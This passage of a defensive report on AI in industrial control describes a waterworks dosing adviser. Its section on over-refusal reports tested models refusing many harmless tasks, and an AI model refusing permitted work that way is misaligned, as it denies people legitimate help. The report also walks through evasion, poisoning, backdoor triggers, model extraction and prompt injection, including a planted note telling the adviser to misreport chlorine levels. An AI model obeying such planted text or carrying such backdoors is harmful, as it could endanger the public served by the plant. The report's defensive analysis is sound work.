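They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS first suspected that the aim was to stop customers reporting outages, but later judged it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate customers. CyOTE's *Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, adds that the attackers arranged a cut in the backup power to a telephone exchange, and that the calls and the power cut together seriously hampered communication among responders. The accounts are compatible, because the first concerns the purpose of the calls and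 the second their effect. Plant operators preparing for such an attack should worry more about the effect. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but they were still running their networks under constraints two months later.

In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. This system is a programmable form of interlock, a set of separate controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the attackers moved from the office network through the plant network to the safety controllers and gained complete remote control of them. In an indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*,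 US prosecutors allege that the attackers designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal.

The attack failed because of bugs in the malware. The malware caused a fault that the safety controllers detected, and they shut the plant down, twice according to the indictment. The investigation that followed found the intruders. A physical key might have stopped them earlier. Some of the controllers accepted new code only when a person had turned a key to "program", but an unknown number were running with the key in that position, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm*. The FBI now advises owners to isolate safety networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, use a one-way gateway for any program that reads safety data, and show operators an alarm whenever a key is on "program".

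None of these attacks involved an AI, but all three are relevant to the waterworks. A replayed chlorine reading would mislead both the adviser and the operator. An intruder at the operator's workstation could ignore the adviser and set the pump. If the interlock were another networked computer, the same intruder might reprogram it before setting the pump.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attackers have often needed much less skill. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released water for about four hours before the operators stopped it. No one was hurt, and Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

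A much larger campaign hit American water systems in the summer of 2026. CISA counted more than 100 targets in July alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, and the effects included boil-water notices and a return to manual operation. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a single attack in Minnesota targeted the operating technology at over 30 systems. Officials suspect Iran-backed hackers, according to CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, but nobody has established who was responsible.

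The attackers had a simple way in. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment. Properly blocking one conduit would probably have kept most of these attackers out.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) then reported more careful preparation, in which attackers were probing controllers with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, and the five US agencies believe that the attackers are exploring plants now to disrupt them later. The targets include safety controllers and the two Siemens controller families that Stuxnet infected. Langner argued in 2013 that copying Stuxnet's methods would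 not require a state's resources. AI lowers the requirement further, since the agencies find that it greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write tools like these scripts.

In these cases the AI belonged to the attackers. None of the accounts describes an attack on an AI component inside a plant, and there seems to be no documented case of one yet. This offers little reassurance, because attackers have little reason to deceive a model at a utility whose controller accepts a default password, and an investigator who finds a bad dose setting may never ask why an AI recommended it. For now, the argument for limiting AI in plants rests on attacks against ordinary equipment and on hypothetical scenarios such as Thapa and colleagues' corrupted grid assistant.

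### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to consider established technology before deciding that a plant needs AI. For plants that do use AI, they distinguish systems that make recommendations from systems that directly control equipment. An owner can put a recommendation through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Direct control is more dangerous because trouble can grow before an operator notices, so the agencies want a person involved whenever AI controls equipment.

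They also want each process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to ordinary automation or manual work, and they want the owner to set thresholds in advance for when to switch. At the waterworks, the rule might be that the operator turns the adviser off whenever its estimate of the chlorine differs from a hand test by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre. The contractor's false note made the estimate 0.4 milligrams per litre too high, so the first hand test would have triggered that rule.

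The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies give no measured error rate, and this reason may weaken as models improve. The same guidance gives other reasons that depend less on progress in AI: an attacker can manipulate a model through its inputs, engineers find it hard to audit a decision they cannot explain, and an AI system may not meet the safety standards that plants have to satisfy.

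The waterworks adviser reads free text, so it presumably contains a language model. Choosing a dose that can make people ill is a safety decision. The operator formally makes that decision, but if the operator accepts nearly every proposal, the model makes it in practice. A safer design splits the adviser into a predictive model that calculates the dose from the readings and a language model that can draw a person's attention to a note but cannot change how far the system corrects a sensor. The contractor would then have had to deceive a person directly about the sensor.

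The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing. The August 2026 warning refers owners to newer official advice on the connections, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology*, from January 2026. No newer guidance devoted to AI in plants seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How much time a limit buys

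Treated water at the waterworks passes through a storage tank on its way to the town. At normal flow the tank holds six hours' worth of water, so its residence time is six hours. Suppose the water mixes completely and the chlorine neither decays nor reacts. If the tank contains C milligrams per litre and the incoming water contains F, the chlorine changes at the rate

dC/dt = (F − C) / 6

with t in hours. The further the tank is from the feed, the faster it moves towards it. Starting from a level C₀, the solution is

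C(t) = F − (F − C₀)e^(−t/6)

Suppose the tank starts at 1 and an attacker gets the operator to dose the incoming water at 5. The tank then follows 5 − 4e^(−t/6). It reaches 4, the level at which the works would tell the town to stop drinking the water, after 6 ln 4, or about 8.3 hours. If the pump can't dose above 3, the tank follows 3 − 2e^(−t/6) instead, which approaches 3 and never reaches 4, no matter how long the attack lasts or what anyone believes about the water.

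The works' own limit of 2.0 is stricter, and the cap looks less impressive against it.

| Highest dose the pump can deliver (mg/L) | Time for the tank to pass 2 mg/L | Time to reach 4 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 3 | 4.2 hours | Never |
| 2 | Never | Never |

A cap of 3 makes the worst outcome impossible and more than doubles the time before the milder one. In that time, somebody at the works must notice the problem, work out what is wrong and change the dose. Suppose an operator tests the water by hand every two hours, and the attack starts just after a test. Without the cap, the water is already over 2.0 by the next test. With the cap, the operator finds out about two hours before the water passes 2.0. If the tests were four hours apart, the operator would have ten minutes.

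The tank's slow response also delays recovery. If the operator doesn't discover the overdose until the concentration reaches 4, and then stops the pump completely, the concentration takes another 4.2 hours to fall back to 2.

The works would be unwise to choose a cap of 2, even though it looks best in the table. After a storm, dirt in the river might use up 1.5 of every 2 milligrams of chlorine, which would leave the water at the bottom of the safe range with no way to add more. A cap of 3 carries a small risk of overdose but keeps enough chlorine available for dirty water. Whoever sets such a limit has to check it against the risks of both too much chlorine and too little.

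A pump that adds at most 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre at normal flow can add up to 6 when the flow halves at night, because the same amount of chlorine goes into half the water. The limit therefore has to adjust to the flow, using a flow meter that the attacker cannot reach over the network. If the town draws water twice as fast on a hot day, the residence time drops to three hours and every time in the table halves. Real tanks also mix imperfectly, so some water reaches the outlet sooner than the formula predicts. The figures are more useful for comparing limits than for planning to the minute.

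### The missing lower limit

Keeping this pump off is safe only until the tank runs down. After the existing interlock stops the pump, a tank at the usual 0.8 falls to 0.5 in 2.8 hours, or sooner if the water is dirty.

A smaller pump solves part of the problem because it keeps dosing at its maximum where the interlock would stop the dosing. For the lower limit, the works could add a second interlock with its own sensor at the tank's outlet. When the chlorine drops to 0.6, this device switches from the main pump to a standby pump that always doses 1 milligram per litre. It has about 65 minutes to make the switch before the tank reaches 0.5, even with no chlorine going in. If the level still falls below 0.5, the device closes the outlet valve and the town draws on its water tower for a while. Closing the valve is the last step because the works also wants to avoid leaving the town without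 water.

This interlock would have stopped the contractor because it reads its own sensor and takes no corrections from maintenance notes. At 0.6 it would have acted, while the adviser was still calculating 1.0. It would also stop the intruder who alters or replays the process sensors' readings. To defeat it, an attacker would have to go to the tank and tamper with a second instrument in a locked cabinet.

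Its value depends on its sharing as little as possible with the equipment it guards, including sensors, power supplies and maintenance staff. Triton is also a good reason to build it from simple relays where they can do the job, because a relay has no program for an attacker to replace.

### Running the plant without the AI

Limits hold the process for some hours, and then people have to run it. Few organisations seem ready to do so. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, cites the survey and argues for making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure measures confidence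 rather than performance, and people who have never tried two days of manual work may be too optimistic.

A fallback is a prepared way to keep the process running safely without the AI. The waterworks needs a dial on the pump that works when the network is down, a hand test kit, a printed table of doses for different flows and levels of cloudiness, and enough trained people. Testing every two hours for 48 hours adds 24 tests to the work of the one operator on each shift. Operators who seldom dose by hand also lose the skill.

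Staff can find out whether the fallback works only by using it. In the first drill, a manager switches off the adviser during an ordinary shift, and the operator sets the dose using the screen and the table. In the second, the manager turns off the screen as well. In the third, staff also lose the phones, as in Ukraine, and have to use radios or walk. Throughout each drill, a second person measures the chlorine level and can end the drill if the level leaves the safe range.

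Staff should record the time from the start of the drill to the first correct manual dose. If the pump has stopped, anything over 2.8 hours is a failure. Staff should also practise the return to normal, including who decides that the adviser is fit to reconnect and on what evidence. Otherwise a tired crew will be tempted to switch the adviser back on because it makes the work easier.

### Cloud links, old equipment and hazards nobody listed

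AI products make it harder to keep plant networks separate because they need data and many run in the supplier's cloud. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some plant devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Thapa and colleagues list segmented networks among the long-standing security assumptions that advanced AI challenges.

How much this matters depends on the speed of the process. Chlorine in the tank changes over hours, so an adviser that gets a copy of the readings once a minute loses almost nothing. A model that helps balance a power grid may have to act much faster than data can travel to the cloud and back, and too fast for a person to approve each action. A model that runs on site, within limits set by ordinary equipment, is a better choice there. Owners can ask suppliers for a version that runs locally, though some owners will have to give up features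 to get it.

One-way export also creates a risk that the gateway does not reduce. The agencies warn that a central store of operating data helps an attacker plan a more precise attack. Stuxnet's creators needed detailed knowledge of the valves and sensors at Natanz, and a supplier's cloud could one day hold that kind of knowledge about hundreds of plants.

Old equipment is a more practical objection, but it is more a reason for physical limits than against them, because a smaller pump, a relay or a locked cabinet works alongside a controller of any age. Software fixes are slower to reach old equipment, since plants run for decades and an owner can't restart a controller whenever a patch appears. In June 2018, Schneider Electric fixed the weakness that Triton had exploited, but the FBI found older versions still in use in 2022. The drawback of a physical limit is the work of installing it.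 Fitting the new outlet valve at the waterworks would interrupt the supply for a day, though only once.

The objection about unforeseen hazards is harder to answer. An interlock covers only the states its designers thought of, as the missing lower limit and Khan's gas turbine both show. Attackers can also exploit an interlock's correct response. Triton's two shutdowns were failures for its creators, but they would have satisfied an attacker who only wanted to stop production.

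Broad limits help a little, even against wrong commands that nobody predicted. If the pump's dose can change by no more than 0.5 milligrams per litre each hour, a wrong command does its harm slowly. The limit also slows an operator responding to a storm, so the works would need a key to override it and would have to guard that key. No set of limits covers everything, so a plant with good interlocks still has to detect when something strange is happening.

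### Where there is no tank

Most human-AI systems don't control pumps or valves. They answer email, approve refunds or summarise documents, so no physical process limits what they can do. Part of the method still works, because the owner can deliberately limit an AI's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a mistake can spread. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment and mention narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, ways to undo an action, and human approval.

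Suppose a company's AI agent pays its suppliers, and the loss to prevent is money sent to a thief. The company asks its bank to refuse payments above $20,000 a day from the account the agent uses, and the agent cannot change this limit. The limit does the same job as the small pump, and like a good interlock it is independent, because the bank's computers share nothing with the agent. The agent works from a copy of the invoices and cannot edit the originals. As a fallback, two employees can pay the most urgent bills by hand, and they practise this twice a year.

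Software has no built-in delay like the tank's, so the company has to add one. It holds every first payment to a new bank account for 24 hours, and an employee phones the supplier during that time on a number from an old contract. The hold annoys honest suppliers, but without it a fraudulent payment could go out within seconds of the agent's mistake.

The analogy is weaker for information, because nobody can take back a customer list once a stranger has read it, whereas a bank can sometimes recover a payment. A limit on how many records the agent can open in an hour reduces the size of a leak, and the separate program that Doshi and colleagues proposed could block some emails before they go out.

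Limiting the AI's physical effects is weakest as a defense where the AI's only output is advice. A hospital can program its infusion pumps to refuse a lethal dose, which limits one effect of a bad recommendation. But if an attacker gets an AI to tell a doctor that a scan is clear, the patient is harmed by not being treated, and there is no machine to limit. The hospital must then rely on the model resisting manipulation and on the doctor looking at the scan.

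## Hardening the AI model, its data and its inputs

A hospital that relies on an AI to read scans needs to know whether someone could alter a scan so that the AI misses a tumour. Researchers in adversarial machine learning answer questions like this by trying to attack models. Over two decades, they have found many attacks but far fewer defences that withstand them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2, current edition March 2025) is the standard catalogue of attacks on AI. It distinguishes predictive AI, which outputs a number or a category, from generative AI, which produces text or other content. It classifies each attack by when it happens (during training or once the model is in use) and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The waterworks adviser counts as both kinds of AI, because it calculates a dose and reads notes. Four attacks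 matter most at the waterworks, and each uses a different link.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Waterworks link | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters the input to a finished model so that its output is wrong | Sensors to AI | The sensor cabinets or their cables |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | Supplier to AI | The supplier's systems, or the data it trains on |
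| Extraction | Studies the outputs to copy the model or recover its data | AI to operator | A view of the proposals and the readings |
| Prompt injection | Plants an instruction in text that the model reads | Notes to AI | A login to the notes form |

### Evasion

The change in an evasion attack is often too small for a person to notice, or looks harmless. Researchers have made a vision model misread a road sign with a few stickers, and fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. To put this as a formula, let x be the adviser's inputs, f(x) the dose it proposes and y the right dose. The largest error an attacker can cause is

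E(x) = max |f(x + δ) − y|, over every change δ in the set Δ

where Δ contains all the changes the attacker is able to make. Many experiments allow any change in which no single input moves by more than a small fixed amount.

Suppose the adviser multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of 0.1 and adds up the results, and suppose its proposal is right before the attack. (All the waterworks figures in this section are invented.) An attacker who shifts every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves the score by

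100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

If the score is in milligrams of chlorine per litre, a shift of 0.5 is enough to take the water from its target of 0.8 to well below the lower limit of 0.5, although no single reading looks odd. An attacker who can reach only three sensors moves the score by 3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015, which is harmless. To move the score by 0.5 through three sensors, the attacker would have to shift each one by about 1.67, or 33 times as far, and a simple check for sudden jumps would catch that.

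The model is the same in both cases. The locks on the cabinets and the layout of the network determine which inputs an attacker can reach, and therefore Δ. Access to inputs also explains why image models are so easy to fool in the laboratory, where someone with the image file can change every pixel slightly. Neural networks respond roughly linearly to small changes, so the tiny effects add up.

The equal weights make the waterworks look safer than it would be, though, because a real adviser would depend heavily on the chlorine sensor. If that reading had a weight of 1, shifting it alone by 0.5 would do as much harm as shifting all hundred inputs did. How far an attacker can shift the reading before somebody notices depends on whether the works has an independent measurement, such as the hand test.

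An attack is also easier with a copy of the model, because the attacker can calculate the worst change directly. Without a copy, the attacker has to experiment, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An online service might answer that many in minutes, but the adviser makes only 96 proposals a day, so 1,000 queries would take over ten days, and the attacker would be tampering with sensors the whole time.

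Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-website detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Poisoning and extraction

Poisoning is a particular problem for industrial plants that use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems. They often retrain the detector because signals drift as the plant runs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor while the retraining data is being collected. The detector then learns to accept such readings and misses the real attack. The waterworks is similarly exposed if its supplier uses the operators' acceptances and rejections to prepare the next update. Someone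 who rejected every high dose for months could bias the updated model towards low ones.

A poisoned model may also contain a backdoor, behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. At the works, the trigger might be a rare combination of flow and cloudiness. Acceptance tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include that combination.

The documented poisoning cases involve systems that kept learning from material that strangers could submit, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter. Few people can feed data to the waterworks' supplier, so an attacker would probably target the model file. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that ordinary intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack for someone who already has access to the computers. In early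 2024, more than 100 malicious models turned up on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They exploited a file format that can run an attacker's code when someone loads the model, and similar models were still appearing a year later.

Attackers usually extract a model to prepare for another attack. If the adviser were a sum of 100 weighted inputs, 100 sufficiently different pairs of readings and proposals would give an attacker 100 equations, enough to solve for every weight. At 96 proposals a day, someone photographing the screens could in principle collect 100 pairs in just over a day, but it would take longer in practice because readings taken 15 minutes apart are so similar. Once the attacker has a working copy, they no longer need the ten days of tampering, because they can rehearse on the copy and touch the real sensors only once.

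### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party plants the sentence, and the victim is often the person using the model. At the waterworks, the dismissed contractor might file a note that instructs the adviser to report that the chlorine is on target, whatever the sensor shows.

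The contractor's original note contained a false statement about the sensor but no instruction, and the adviser used the statement exactly as its supplier had intended. Many defences work by keeping instructions apart from data, which does not help here because the false statement is itself data.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training is one of the few defences against evasion that have held up. Developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model the right answer for each. They choose the model's parameters to minimise the average of E(x) from the earlier formula, rather than the average error on unaltered inputs as in ordinary training.

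This defence usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs and needs much more computing. The linear example shows roughly why accuracy falls. Halving every weight to 0.05 halves the attacker's effect to 0.25, but it also halves the adviser's response when a real storm changes the readings. Vassilev and colleagues find a similar trade-off in the other two resilient defences. One adds random noise to the input and takes the most likely answer. The other uses mathematical proofs to establish how a network will behave, but it does not yet scale to large models.

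Provenance checks establish where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For model files, Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums (short codes that change if the file changes), followed by a trial in an isolated environment. These checks take time but don't reduce the model's accuracy. The works might hold each update for a week while testing the new model on last year's readings. But a signature only proves that the supplier signed the file, so a foreign intelligence service with access to the supplier's systems could alter the model before the supplier signs it.

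Input filters are separate models that look for signs of an attack in the text, and they are easy to add. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences, including four input filters. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When attackers adapted to each defence, all twelve failed, most of them more than 90% of the time. Two that had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

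Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers, but filters raised more false alarms than the other defences. If a filter at the waterworks holds back a genuine note about a broken sensor, the adviser will go on trusting that sensor. Based on the study, buyers could also ask a supplier whether the product's testers knew how its defence worked and had time to adapt to it.

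### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The twelve defences were special instructions, extra training, filters and hidden checks, and each depends on a model recognising or resisting an attack. CaMeL, which came out of Google DeepMind in 2025, instead limits what an attack can do if it misleads the model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a number. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, recording where each value came from and checking the security rules before every action.

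The adviser's plan would be to read the sensors, have the quarantined model pick out any sensor correction from the notes, calculate the dose and display it. A hidden instruction to report the chlorine as on target can't add a step to that plan. But the plan would still accept the contractor's false 0.4, because it calls for a number from the notes. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still alter a value, which is why CaMeL also needs rules about values. The works could use the two-person rule for corrections, and CaMeL could enforce it because it tracks which form each number came from.

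This protection reduces the number of tasks that AI systems complete. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models on industrial asset management tasks. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. They had switched off CaMeL's rules about values, which reduce its usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that these rules halve CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. They also found gaps through which secrets could escape its tracking. Their own system always runs its checks, yet it completes about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without its rules about values. Attacks on their system succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

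Limiting an agent's permissions is simpler. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its limits lower performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use, and tests them assuming the attacker already has complete control of the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) places the permissions in the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, where the model cannot change them. But permissions are coarse. An agent allowed to send email can still send a secret in a plausible email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

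The waterworks should lose less than these figures suggest. Much of CaMeL's loss comes from having to plan a task before seeing the data. An office assistant faces a new task every few minutes, but the adviser repeats the same task every 15 minutes. An engineer can therefore write the plan once by hand and test it thoroughly.

### Current models in late 2026

Models have become much harder to fool with planted text. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to fool 13 leading models this way. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

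Later models resist prompt injection even better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.6% against Anthropic's Mythos 5, the previous best. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

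A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on where it is working. VentureBeat compares two settings for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker's overall chance of success would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, so some targets evidently resist repeated attempts. Repetition still helps attackers, but the surrounding system can make it harder. For example, a contractor who files 200 notes in a week is easy to spot, and the form could reject any notes after the tenth.

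Models that better resist attacks can also refuse more harmless work. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 but refused too much in coding tests related to cybersecurity. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark's setting with attacks. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed.

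Testing is moving towards finished products. Several leading developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for successful injections against agents in the form customers use, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

All of these tests concern planted text, so they don't measure how well the part of the adviser that calculates the dose would resist altered readings. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still regarded defending against evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

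### The case for securing components first

There is a good argument for spending most of the money on the model and the other components before addressing how they interact, because the security of a single component can be measured. A fall in the attack success rate against a model from 5.5% to 2.0% is a clear improvement, and buyers can use such figures to compare suppliers. The security of the adviser, the operator and the notes form together is much harder to measure, though end-to-end tests are an attempt to do so.

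Each component also has an owner responsible for fixing it. The supplier has to retrain the adviser if it follows a planted instruction, but if the problem is in how the notes form and the adviser interact, the works and the supplier can each wait for the other to act. And fixing a component protects everyone who uses it. One update can protect hundreds of waterworks, including small ones with no security staff. The organisers of the March 2026 competition pass the successful attacks to the models' developers for this reason.

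The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 also support the argument, because most of the intruders didn't need to exploit a subtle interaction between parts of the system. A town with one technician should change its passwords before it holds a workshop on control structures.

Experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues support component security, even though the researchers set out to criticise it. They tested systems in which one AI agent gives work to others. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. When each agent had its own CaMeL, the figure fell to 0.2%, so securing the agents individually prevented nearly all the successful attacks.

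All the remaining successful attacks took the same route, however. One agent passed untrusted text to a second agent, which treated it as an instruction because it came from its usual source of instructions. An attacker who finds this route can keep using it, so a failure rate of 0.2% is less reassuring than it would be if failures were random. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, securing each agent does not guarantee the security of a hierarchy of two or more such agents with access to any untrusted source. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately between agents. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered performance on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points.

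The other advantages are weaker than they look. Measurements for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, so a buyer who sees a single figure has to ask which setting produced it. A fix with one owner may still arrive late, since Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that distribution, integration, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent the use of existing fixes. A shared component also spreads weaknesses as well as fixes. In the March competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several families of models.

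*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a literature review that examining the elements of AI security in isolation is no longer enough. The paper doesn't measure how much this approach would miss. We can get some idea from the waterworks by imagining that its supplier has solved the whole problem.

### The waterworks with a perfect model

Suppose that slightly altered readings never mislead the adviser, that it never obeys text in a note, and that its training data was clean.

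| Attack | With a perfectly robust model | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in many readings | Vanishes | The proposal hardly changes |
| An instruction hidden in a note | Vanishes | The adviser treats notes only as data |
| A backdoor from poisoned training data | Vanishes | The training data was clean |
| The contractor's false correction of 0.4 | **Remains** | The note is plausible, and the adviser is supposed to use such notes |
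| A sensor that shows 0.5 when chlorine is at 1.8 | **Remains** | More chlorine is the right response to a reading of 0.5 |
| An hour of replayed readings | **Remains** | The readings are genuine but old |
| A false call from the water laboratory | **Remains** | The call goes to the operator |
| A different model in the supplier's update | **Remains** | The robust model is no longer the one running |
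| An intruder at the operator's workstation | **Remains** | The intruder sets the pump without the AI |

All four deliberate scenarios for "raise the dose" are among those that remain. This doesn't show that most real attacks would survive a perfect model, because STPA-Sec looks for this kind of scenario. The attacks that a perfect model would stop are also worth stopping, since one of them, hiding an instruction in a note, takes no skill and needs only a login.

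Even a more capable model cannot tell whether the contractor's note is true if its inputs are the same either way. Suppose the sensor reads 0.6 on two days, with the same note on file. The note is true on the first day, when the water contains 1.0, and false on the second, when it contains 0.6. The adviser's inputs are identical, so its estimate must be the same on both days, and it will be wrong by at least 0.2 on one or both of them. Only another input can help, such as a hand test or a record of the sensor's last calibration. A capable model might request one, but somebody at the works has to provide it.

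Hardening the model matters more for an AI agent that reads strangers' email and can make payments, because a hidden instruction is probably the easiest way to attack it. A robust model would remove much of the danger, but it would still pay a convincing false invoice, for the same reason that the adviser accepts the false note.

The waterworks can't retrain the model, so it should use its contract to get what only the supplier can provide: signed updates, a dose calculation that free text cannot influence, and test results that include the setting and the number of attempts. Its own staff can then focus on the six attacks that would remain even if the supplier did everything perfectly.

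## Protecting trust between operators, AI and colleagues

Of the six attacks that would still work if the model were perfect, five succeed only if the operator believes something false, such as a note, a reading or a caller's story. The operator can't check everything, so the waterworks needs its people to trust each source about as much as it deserves. An attacker can benefit from making them trust a source too much or too little.

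*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a partner will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output without forming an independent judgement. A tired operator may have doubts about the AI and still accept its proposal.

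### How reliance rises and falls

People often start by trusting a machine too much. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, and used it even when their own judgement was better. After some experience with the aid, they neglected it even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own removed the neglect.

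Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong proposal even when the screen contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no warning. In the contractor's attack, the operator could see a true reading of 0.6 on the screen and still accepted a lower dose.

Too little trust also does damage. Suppose the adviser gets 5% of its doses wrong and an operator working alone gets 10% wrong. (All the waterworks figures in this section are invented.) Over the 96 doses in a day, the adviser makes about five mistakes and the operator about ten. An attacker who makes the adviser seem so unreliable that operators ignore it therefore doubles the number of wrong doses, without needing further access to the plant. If the operators were more accurate than the adviser, the same attack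 would reduce the number of wrong doses.

The aim is therefore calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the AI's reliability at the given task. This is hard to achieve because an AI that gives excellent advice in calm weather may give poor advice in a storm.

### A model of reliance under attack

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, turn this rise and fall into a formula. After each task, a person's reliance on the AI becomes a weighted average of the old reliance and the latest experience, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With their weight of 0.8 on the past, it is

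new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × latest experience

The simulated person follows the AI when reliance is at least 0.7 and otherwise decides alone. The full model also accounts for the person's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and urgency. The example below leaves these factors out, assumes a starting value of 0.9, and counts a visible error as 0 and a good result as 1.

| What the operator sees | Calculation | Reliance | Does the operator follow the AI? |
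|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.90 | Yes |
| A visible error | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.72 | Yes |
| A second error | 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.58 | No |
| A good result | 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.66 | No |
| Another good result | 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.73 | Yes |

For a defender, the second and last rows matter most. After the first error the operator is still following the adviser, so the waterworks has to investigate then rather than wait for the operator to lose patience. By the last row the operator is following it again after two good proposals, which take half an hour. Nobody has found the cause of the errors by then. A better rule would keep the adviser switched off until somebody has, however sensible its later proposals look.

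The formula also depends on what the operator can see. If a wrong dose goes unnoticed, the formula counts it as a good experience and reliance rises. The contractor's false note had this effect because the adviser kept calculating that the water was on target.

Fan and colleagues simulated runs of ten tasks with an AI that was right 80% of the time and a person who was right 90% of the time. As the number of attacks rose, the damage peaked early and then levelled off or fell, because the simulated person had stopped following the AI. A quiet period after a strange error is therefore weak evidence that an attack is over. When they varied the settings, the person's accuracy affected the outcome more than the AI's did, and people who needed less convincing to follow the AI were easier to harm. Both results are reasons to keep operators good at dosing by hand.

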